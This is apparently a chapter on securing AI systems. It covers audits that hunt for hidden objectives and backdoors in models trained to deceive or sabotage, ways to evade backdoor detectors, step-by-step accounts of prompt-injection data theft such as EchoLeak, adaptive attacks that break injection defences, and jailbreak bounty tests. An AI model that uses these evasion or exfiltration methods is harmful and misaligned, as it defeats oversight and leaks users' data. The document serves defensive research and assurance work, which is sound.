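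The three teams with full access found the objective, and the fourth did not. The successful methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. One technique in the study was to make the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to conceal its objective only when replying as the assistant. The experiment is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence that interpretability helps, since the successful teams could also search the data that had taught the model its objective.

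Human teams are also hard to recruit, and they can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them all not to admit it. With only a chat interface, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write the beginnings of many texts, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format.

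Interpretability tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess. With sparse autoencoders, the agent discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without them. Two prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

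Part of the problem was that the agent used the evidence badly. For one model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable one might do better. The benchmark also counts an attempt as successful if any of ten guesses is right, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would report misbehavior in a model that has none.

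Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested auditing on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide.

A newer technique from Anthropic, natural language autoencoders (2026), translates activations into readable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents equipped with the technique outperformed others at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without that model's training data. The text is a hypothesis about the activations, and the researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods.

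In all of these tests, someone planted the behaviour by training the model on a narrow set of examples. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that the results may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces. The success rates could therefore be higher than they would be for a model that became deceptive during ordinary training.

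### Detecting backdoors

Malware scanners can't detect a backdoor in the weights because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, a backdoored model has learned its behaviour and contains no malicious code. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for such models that relies on their tendency to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor:

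1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write freely, using 510 combinations of settings. Some of the outputs reproduce training examples that include the trigger.
2. It collects phrases that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each phrase before ordinary prompts and ranks the phrases by how much they act like triggers. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal one, while the rest of the prompt interacts with it only weakly.
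4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that responded to a trigger with a fixed sentence, and five of six that responded with insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, because a scanner with a rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time. The last step also needs a measure of bad behaviour, and the researchers used a different one for each of the two tasks.

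The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase, since part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. But the scanner relies on memorised phrases, which is a weakness when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

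*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method applies when someone planted the backdoor by fine-tuning (further training an existing model). It subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves a matrix of changes. It then multiplies each token's internal representation by this matrix and measures the size of the result. A token that the suspect learned to respond to should give an unusually large result.

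The raw sizes are nearly useless on their own, because some tokens give large results after any fine-tuning. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean models:

z = (score − clean average) / clean standard deviation

Suppose one token scores 9, with a clean average of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while another scores 3, with a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their z-scores are 1 and 10, so the second token is much more suspicious. In one test with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

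Khilar's method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. In a separate test that adjusted for the overall size of the changes, it raised no false alarms on six clean models. However, an attacker who knows the formula can add it to the training as a penalty. When Khilar did this with two triggers, the method no longer identified either one, although the backdoors still worked every time. The experiments were also limited to a synthetic task and models with fewer than half a billion weights.

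Another limit is that the method can find a trace of the trigger in weights that the model doesn't need to carry out the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways of comparing a suspect model with its base model. The best method translated the changes in the weights into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the hidden behaviour was among the top ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, which a real auditor would not, so this result isn't a detection rate.

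They also found two attacks, and no single method resisted both. The first reorders the hidden neurons, which leaves the network's function unchanged, as swapping h1 and h2 does. This hid the backdoor from methods that compare weights, though an auditor could try to match the neurons up again first, much as attackers match disguised weights on a phone to a public model. Methods that compare activations or outputs resisted the reordering but failed against the second attack, in which the attacker trains the model to show no trace of the backdoor on ordinary text.

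Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same trigger phrases with normal answers. One method that searches the weights for triggers ranked the phrases just as highly in these harmless models. The method was detecting that a model had learned to recognise a phrase, which is not enough to show a backdoor. Khilar's tests partly address this problem by including decoy phrases with honest answers, which the method under test had to rank below the real trigger.

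Detecting a backdoor when it activates may be easier than finding it beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers that use a test model's activations to predict when it is about to misbehave. Given one prompt that would activate the backdoor and one that would not, the classifiers scored the first as more suspicious over 99% of the time. Such a classifier could protect a running service, but it wouldn't help a company decide whether a model is safe to install.

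Some backdoors may be impossible to find by inspection. Khilar summarises proofs by cryptographers that certain kinds of network can contain backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. The proofs also assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. They may not apply to backdoors planted by training on poisoned examples, because an auditor may be able to recover a trigger that a model can learn this way.

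### Full understanding or one tool among several?

Supporters of interpretability hope it will eventually provide evidence about inputs nobody has tested. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers it overwhelmingly important to learn what models are thinking and how they operate, and notes that most people assumed for decades that this was impossible. Olah's comparison supports the hope, since reverse engineers have come to understand very large programs that once looked like meaningless bytes.

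Others doubt that researchers can ever reverse engineer a large model completely. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that the field is unlikely to produce a highly reliable detector of deception. He still recommends using interpretability alongside other safeguards, because an imperfect method can catch problems that the others miss.

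The evidence so far favours Nanda's position. When a tool turns up a suspected trigger, anyone with the model can enter it and see whether the model misbehaves, so a positive finding can be very strong evidence. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence when every detector has known ways to fail. An auditor can reasonably reject a model because of what these tools find, but shouldn't approve one merely because they find nothing. A later section covers how such findings fit into a wider argument for assurance.

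### What a binary analyst needs to learn

Some of a binary analyst's habits are directly useful for studying trained networks. Analysts compare a program before and after a patch to see what changed, and Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues approach a fine-tuned model the same way. An analyst who suspects that a function decrypts data will run it on known input before relying on that label, and a label for a network's feature should be tested in the same way. People who study malware also expect its author to anticipate their tools, so they are likely to ask early on whether an attacker could train a model to evade a detector.

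Disassembly doesn't help an analyst interpret a matrix of learned numbers. Features are often directions spread over many neurons, so the analyst needs enough linear algebra to measure how far a list of activations points in a given direction and to find the main directions in which two sets of weights differ.

She also needs statistics, because a search over a whole vocabulary produces some high scores by chance. If the z scores of a clean model followed a normal distribution, about 66 of its 49,152 tokens would score above 3, and an analyst who treated 3 as suspicious would mistake them for possible triggers. Searching several parts of the network makes high scores by chance even more likely. Khilar's method keeps each token's highest score across the parts it reads, and it allows for this by computing the same maximum when it compares clean models with one another.

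## Can application security protect an assistant that reads untrusted text?

A model with no backdoor may still follow an attacker's instructions if they appear in an email or web page that its user asked it to read. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker never interacts with the model directly, and the user has done nothing wrong. Security engineers have dealt with two similar flaws for decades. One can be fixed completely, but the fix doesn't work for language models. The other suggests how to limit the damage.

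### Commands, data and confused deputies

The first flaw is SQL injection, in which a database treats a user's text as part of a command because the program sent the two together. A website that looks up customers by surname can prevent this with a parameterised query, which is a command with a blank where the surname will go. The database works out the command's structure before it fills in the blank. If a visitor types database commands into the form, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname instead of running the commands.

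Language models have no equivalent of the placeholder that keeps data separate from instructions in a parameterised SQL query. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model doesn't distinguish data from instructions because it only predicts the next token. In his example, a job candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it. The developer can put tags around the CV and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. But the tags and the instruction are more tokens in the same text, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training.

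David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because web developers may expect a fix as complete as the parameterised query. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) use the same comparison more hopefully in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They argue that changing the structure of queries worked against SQL injection after attempts to recognise malicious input had failed, so designers of AI agents should also look for a structural solution outside the model. The two accounts disagree more about the analogy than about the remedy, because David C also recommends safeguards that don't depend on the model.

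He thinks a better comparison is the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. In the classic example, a compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics. The folder also held a file of billing records. A user who couldn't write there told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name. The compiler never checked whether the user had permission to write to that file, so it overwrote the billing records.

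An assistant with access to an employee's mailbox and files is also a deputy, and anyone who can email the employee can try to give it instructions. Programmers can fix an ordinary deputy by making it use the requester's permissions for the requester's files. But a language model can't reliably tell whose request it is following, which is why David C calls models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to consider not using a model where the remaining risk is too high.

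### How EchoLeak got data out of Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its public identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the finders' account. The attacker has no access to the victim's company except by email. The victim is an employee who uses Copilot in the normal way, and Copilot can read whatever she can. The data crossed four trust boundaries:

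1. From the email to the prompt: Copilot retrieved the attacker's email when the employee later asked a question. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the email read like a request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through.
2. From internal files to the answer: the prompt now contained both outside text and company data. The model followed the email and put sensitive details into a web address in its answer. A filter was supposed to remove outside links, but it missed one of the standard ways of writing them.
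3. From the answer to the network: a link leaks nothing until someone clicks it. The attacker therefore had the model present the address as an image, which a browser tries to load automatically.
4. From the company to the attacker: Copilot's page could load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so Teams passed the data to the attacker's server.

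The employee would have seen at most a broken image. The email had also told Copilot not to mention it.

Only the first of these failures is specific to language models. Web developers know the others well: an incomplete filter, automatic loading of outside content, and a trusted server that fetches URLs supplied by untrusted parties. Fixing any one of these three would have stopped the attack, and such a fix can be complete, unlike a better classifier. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips embedded images and the kind of link the filter missed from incoming external content.

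Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* records that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used for concrete data theft from a production system, which is a little strong because it was a demonstration without victims. *Trust No AI* (2024) also describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, in which an email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. That attack required the victim to click, a step that EchoLeak removed.

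A related flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the agent's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have noticed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

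More problems with Copilot emerged in 2026, when Varonis found a data leak and Måløy described a self-spreading attack on Copilot for Word. The second is more worrying because an assistant that both reads and writes documents can pass an attacker's instructions to the next person's assistant. Closing a single route out of the company, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak, may not stop such an attack from spreading inside it.

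### Training and filtering

Some defences try to stop the model from following injected instructions. Developers mark which text came from outside, train the model to ignore instructions in that text, or use a second model to filter it. Many of these defences stopped nearly every attack in tests that used a fixed list, but a real attacker can change an attack when it fails.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's restrictions. In the automated attacks, a program generated texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best-scoring texts to write the next batch. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers.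 Adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table gives results for five of the prompt-injection defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
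| PIGuard | Filters outside text with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the model without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. On a selected subset of tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human attackers in all of them. The human figure counts a success by anyone in the group, so it doesn't show that a typical participant could do the same. The automated attackers also had ample computing power and could see the filters' confidence scores, which a stranger sending an email could not see. The results are strong evidence that a determined expert can break these defences, but they don't measure how often ordinary criminals would succeed.

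Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against a weaker and more realistic attacker, who learns only how often an injection worked and has six rounds to improve it. On GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the filter PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Another filter, DataFilter, let through 12.6% of the fixed attacks and 33.4% of the adapted ones. With PIGuard or a similar classifier in place, agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks.

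The adapted attacks succeeded most often when the user's request was vague. Against PIGuard, they succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, but 54.2% when the user had told the agent to follow instructions in outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page. In the second case, the agent is supposed to take instructions from the page, so an attacker only has to add an item that looks like the others.

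Models themselves have become harder to mislead. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, with no added defence, in only 0.3% of cases. But attackers who keep trying succeed more often. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on coding agents using a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last figure would be above 99%, so some of the test scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

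Low success rates are also less reassuring when the attacker has many targets. If an injection works 1% of the time and the attacker emails 10,000 people whose assistants read their mail, about 100 assistants will follow it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, as long as they aren't the only defense.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Design-level defences start from the assumption that the model will sometimes be deceived. The simplest, least privilege, gives an agent only the permissions its task requires. The shop's daily cap on automatic refunds, in the earlier threat model, follows the same idea. David C reports a stricter rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, its permissions drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email then couldn't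 open the company's files, because the stranger can't. This rule would have stopped EchoLeak at the second boundary, but it would also block the sort of task people buy assistants for, such as comparing a supplier's email with an internal contract.

Another safeguard is to ask the user for approval before any consequential action. This works best when the requests are rare and specific, because someone who gets forty a day will start approving them without reading. Each request should also show the actual file and recipient from the tool call, since a model manipulated by untrusted text might describe the action misleadingly.

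Data-flow tracking is more selective, because it restricts an action according to where its data came from. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two models. A privileged model, which never reads outside text, writes a short program to carry out the user's request. A quarantined model reads the outside text and returns values such as a date or an address, but it can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how the interpreter records where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

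Suppose an employee tells such an assistant to send the draft budget to a consultant, using the address in the consultant's latest email. An attacker has sent an email in the consultant's name that contains the attacker's own address. The assistant would proceed like this:

1. The privileged model writes a program that finds the email, extracts the address, opens the budget and sends it.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels its contents untrusted.
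3. The quarantined model extracts the address, and the interpreter gives the address the same label because it came from the email.
4. The interpreter opens the budget and labels it private.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a company rule that private files may go only to addresses the user typed or the company directory contains. The address meets neither condition, so the interpreter blocks the message.

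The attacker can't get past the interpreter with a persuasive email, because the rule applies regardless of what the email says. The email also can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before either model processed the email.

Suppose the email is genuine and the consultant has changed her address. The program and the labels are the same as before, so the interpreter blocks this message too. The labels record where the address came from, not whether it is correct. The employee can approve an exception or type the address herself, but she should first confirm it another way, such as by phoning the consultant. If she copies it from a fraudulent email, the interpreter will treat the attacker's address as trusted.

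The rule also does nothing about harms that need no tool call. If the employee asks only for a summary of the email, the attacker could have written it so that the quarantined model falsely reports an overdue invoice and new bank details. The interpreter wouldn't block the summary, since she asked for it, and she may then make the payment herself. Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded such cases from its goals. A note saying that the summary rests entirely on an outside email wouldn't correct the false details, but it might make her more careful.

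### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of these defences use *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated workplaces with 97 user tasks, 70 tools and 27 attacker goals. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It stopped every attack of the kind it was designed to stop, but used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

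The benchmark counted two attacks on CaMeL as successful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains that in one, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a document, and the attacker had changed the document. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews containing words that the benchmark took as a sign of success.

In later tests, CaMeL was much less useful. Garby and colleagues reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its policy checks. For *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 harder tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used newly generated attack cases.

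| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed without protection | Tasks completed with protection | Successful attacks with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original results on AgentDojo | 84% | 77% | None within its stated goals |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% (policy checks off) | 37.5% | None in completed runs |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 0% |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | Not given | 27.5% | 2.5% |

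The zero in the third row partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. Every task requires the agent to change its plan after reading something, such as a checkout page that requires the customer to log in first. CaMeL fixes its program beforehand, so it was almost bound to fail. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such a change. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which would have been the usual way to approve an exception. Everyday work probably falls between the two benchmarks. The 2.5% in the last row may be a single case, since all the attack rates in that test are multiples of 2.5%.

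*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the drop in task performance from using CaMeL will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That may be true of tasks that fail because of a badly written program. But Garby and colleagues got the same 37.5% from two different models, and they blame rules so strict that many of the tasks became impossible.

Their analysis also suggests where the burdensome policy checks are most needed. The banking test pairs 16 user tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool call or file that the program for the user's task would never include. Writing the program before reading outside text is generally enough to stop these attacks, so the policy checks matter mainly for the other 47. In one exception, with the checks off, the privileged model was told to follow the instructions in a file. It wrote a program that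 would carry out whatever instructions the file contained, and the attack succeeded.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, lets the privileged model approve specific uses of outside data in its program before it sees that data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks when there was no attack. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both involving a user who had asked the agent to make a payment as instructed in a file. The results are promising, but they come from only 16 tasks, and a privileged model that approved too much would undo the protection.

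They also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. In a simplified example, a program sets a public marker to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a private bank balance is below $10,000. If the change happens, the interpreter labels the marker private. Otherwise, the marker keeps its public label, even though its value still depends on the balance. The interpreter will then allow a later step to email an outsider whenever the marker is "yes". Garby and colleagues closed this kind of gap in their own interpreter and had a computer check the proof.

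Few studies have tested design-level defences against adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written to persuade the rule-writing model succeeded only 2.6% of the time, perhaps because its disguise also made it less persuasive to the agent. The test used one small model and has not been peer reviewed, and Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. Ma and colleagues used a stronger search for attacks, which succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini and 52.4% with no defence. So far, design-level defences seem to withstand adaptive attackers better than filters do.

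The more open-ended an assistant's job is, the harder it is to protect the assistant without making it less useful. An assistant that copies invoice totals into a spreadsheet can work under strict rules and rarely needs an exception. One that handles a whole inbox has to act on strangers' requests, and none of the defences that Li and colleagues tested combined good security with nearly normal usefulness on tasks like that. A cautious company could let the assistant draft replies and have staff send them. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may give a warning.

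## How does security work become evidence that others can rely on?

A company that buys an email assistant can seldom repeat researchers' tests of such systems and may never see the assistant's code, so it has to rely on other people's work. To judge that work, it needs to know exactly what the seller claims and how each piece of evidence supports or weakens the claim.

### An assurance case for one claim

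An assurance case is a document that states a claim, presents the evidence, and gives an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. It also lists the assumptions the argument depends on. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have asked for similar documents, called safety cases, for decades.

Suppose the seller's assistant uses an interpreter like CaMeL's. The seller claims that until the end of June, version 3 will not email a private file to any address that the user hasn't typed or approved and that isn't in the company directory. The claim depends on four narrower ones:

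| Narrower claim | Evidence | Assumption that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every outgoing email passes through the interpreter | Code audit, penetration test | No other program can use the mailbox |
| The interpreter labels private files as private | Code audit, fuzzing | Staff keep private files in the folders marked private |
| The interpreter stops those files from going to other addresses | Tests of the rule, red-team exercise | An attacker can't add an address to the directory |
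| The service is running version 3 | Signature on the release, attestation | The hardware's signing key is still secret |

All four have to be true. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each and her doubts are independent, she should be only about 81% sure that all four hold (0.95⁴). She should also check whether this is the claim she needs. It covers only email, so it could be true of an assistant that uploads private files to a public website.

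An assurance case can also give false comfort, because the people who write it usually want it to succeed. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. One remedy is to have a second team look for false assumptions, and to publish its findings with the case.

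### What one audit established

In a code audit, specialists read a program's source code and test it for flaws. An early AI example is the audit of safetensors, a format that stores only a model's numbers. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that Hugging Face ordered the audit in collaboration with EleutherAI and Stability AI, two other organisations that released models. Two consultants from the auditor, Trail of Bits (2023), examined the safetensors library from 20 to 24 March 2023, for a total of two person-weeks. They had the source code and documentation, and used static and dynamic testing.

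Clark (2023) reported in *Import AI 331* that the auditors found no critical flaw. But they found that the description of the format was imprecise in places, and that missing checks allowed polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once and can therefore mislead a scanner. The maintainers fixed both problems, and the auditors reviewed the fixes. The three organisations then decided to move towards making safetensors their default.

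This was a reasonable use of the audit, since they needed to know whether the library was safe enough to replace pickle. The audit is much weaker evidence about later versions of the library or other programs that read the same files, and it is no evidence of whether a model's weights contain a backdoor. The sponsors had an interest in a good result, but they published the full report, so others could check what the auditors had covered. Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023), the firm's web page for this audit, now also lists two audits of newer AI systems from September 2026, one of OpenAI's OpenClaw and one of the server memory of Google's Private AI Compute.

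Other evidence has different limits.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Competent people examined this version and found only the listed flaws | Later versions and anything outside the agreed scope |
| Penetration test | Testers with a stated amount of time got no further into this installation than they report | Routes they didn't try, and later changes to accounts or settings |
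| Fuzzing campaign | A stated number of inputs caused no failure that the tool could detect | Code the inputs never reached, and wrong results that look normal |
| Red-team exercise | A stated effort did or didn't produce the harmful behaviour | What people with more time or other ideas would find |
| Model signature | The holder of a particular key signed exactly these files | Whether the model behaves well |
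| Attestation | Particular hardware measured particular software | Whether the software is any good, and whether someone has tampered with the hardware |

The interpretability tools described earlier are closest to the red-team row.

A signature proves where a model came from, which helps only if the customer has some other reason to trust the signer. To sign a model, the developer's software computes a fingerprint of each file, lists the fingerprints, and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the fingerprints and check the signature. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool that does this for models of any format. The check fails if somebody alters even one weight on a download site or on the customer's own disk. But it still passes if the model has a backdoor because the developer unknowingly trained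 it on poisoned data.

### Three hundred tests without a failure

Evidence about a model's behaviour usually comes from repeated trials. The earlier figure of about 300 attempts for 95% confidence assumes that the trials are independent and that each fails with the same probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

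If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the tester wrote ten questions, each in 30 different wordings. If all the versions of a question tend to pass or fail together, she has closer to ten independent trials than 300, and ten trials without a failure still allow for a failure rate of up to 26%.

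Unreported tests can mislead just as badly. A developer might have 20 versions of a model that each fail 1% of the time, give each version 300 trials, and keep any that pass them all. There is about a 63% chance that at least one version will pass by luck. Anyone relying on its result needs to see the results for the other 19 versions.

Even with perfect records, the 1% limit applies only to inputs drawn the way the tester drew hers, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Suppose a model always fails when a prompt contains a particular phrase and never fails otherwise, and the phrase appears in one in ten million ordinary prompts. A test of three hundred ordinary prompts will almost certainly find no failures, and fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts will in fact cause one, but an attacker who knows the phrase can make the model fail every time.

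Results from deliberate attacks are most useful when they state how much effort the attackers spent and what they had access to. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get past a prototype set of filters with a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours in total and did not find one. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more permissive version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. Four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Because the two versions differed, the tests don't show how much difference the extra attackers made, but nobody could have relied on the first result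 to judge the second version.

### Checking software on someone else's servers

Tests and audits apply to a particular version, and a customer of a cloud service can't see which version is answering. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced at the start as a way to check a promise about prompts, is the best-known attempt to close this gap. An outside researcher can check a release roughly as follows:

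1. She downloads the published software and confirms that its measurement appears in Apple's public log.
2. She runs it on her own Mac, in a virtual machine that Apple supplies for the purpose.
3. She sends it test requests, reads the source code that Apple has published for some of the components, and reverse engineers the rest.
4. She looks for any way in which a prompt could stay on the server after the reply or leave it by another route.

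Users' devices send requests only to servers that attest to software in Apple's log, so a researcher's findings about that software apply to the software that handles real prompts. Such findings are much better evidence than a private audit because anyone with the skill can repeat the work. However, a logging bug could affect users during the 90 days Apple allows itself for publishing a release.

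The argument also depends on the attestation being true. Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to Intel's and AMD's servers can falsify it. For speed, these TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same content at the same address always has the same encrypted form. An observer who sees an address hold A7, then 3C, then A7 again knows that the first and third values were equal, without knowing what they were. Enough such repetitions during a cryptographic calculation can reveal the secret key.

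Three attacks published in 2025 placed a small device between the processor and its memory. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester and colleagues) used a $50 circuit board to redirect the processor's reads and writes, which defeated protections in Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. *WireTap* (Seto and colleagues) recorded memory traffic and recovered the key that an SGX machine uses for attestation. In October, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended this approach to the newer DDR5 memory and to Intel's TDX, with equipment costing less than $1,000. Anyone who holds an attestation key can sign a false statement that a machine is running approved software. *TEE.fail* showed that this also undermines Nvidia's confidential computing on GPUs, which relies on a TEE in the CPU.

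Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks are outside their products' threat models. AMD planned no fix, and Intel pointed to the cost of stronger memory protection. The reply is accurate, and the attacks matter little to customers who worry only about hackers on the internet. But many customers buy a TEE so that they don't have to trust the data centre's owner, who has all the physical access the attacks require. Their assurance case now needs evidence about locks, guards and staff, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

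None of the three attacks was on Apple's servers, which use Apple's own chips. Apple also tries to protect its servers from attackers with physical access. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the case, fits a switch that detects opening, and has an outside observer watch the checks at the data centre. Requests travel through a relay run by another company, so someone who had taken over one server couldn't steer a particular person's prompts to it. These precautions are sensible, but customers mostly have to trust Apple that they are in place, because a researcher can't inspect a data centre from a Mac.

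### Reporting flaws and paying for them

An assurance case goes out of date when someone finds a flaw. In coordinated disclosure, the finder privately tells the maintainer, who prepares a fix, and the details become public only after users have had a chance to install it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* follows one case through these stages. The security firm Zafran found that Diffusers, a library for image-generating models, checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so a model could pass the check and still run code the user hadn't allowed. Zafran reported two such flaws on 19 March 2026. On 1 May, Hugging Face released a version that does the check at the moment of loading, and the CVE records appeared later that month. Zafran published its research on 27 July, 87 days after the fix, so people who had updated promptly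 were already protected when the full explanation came out.

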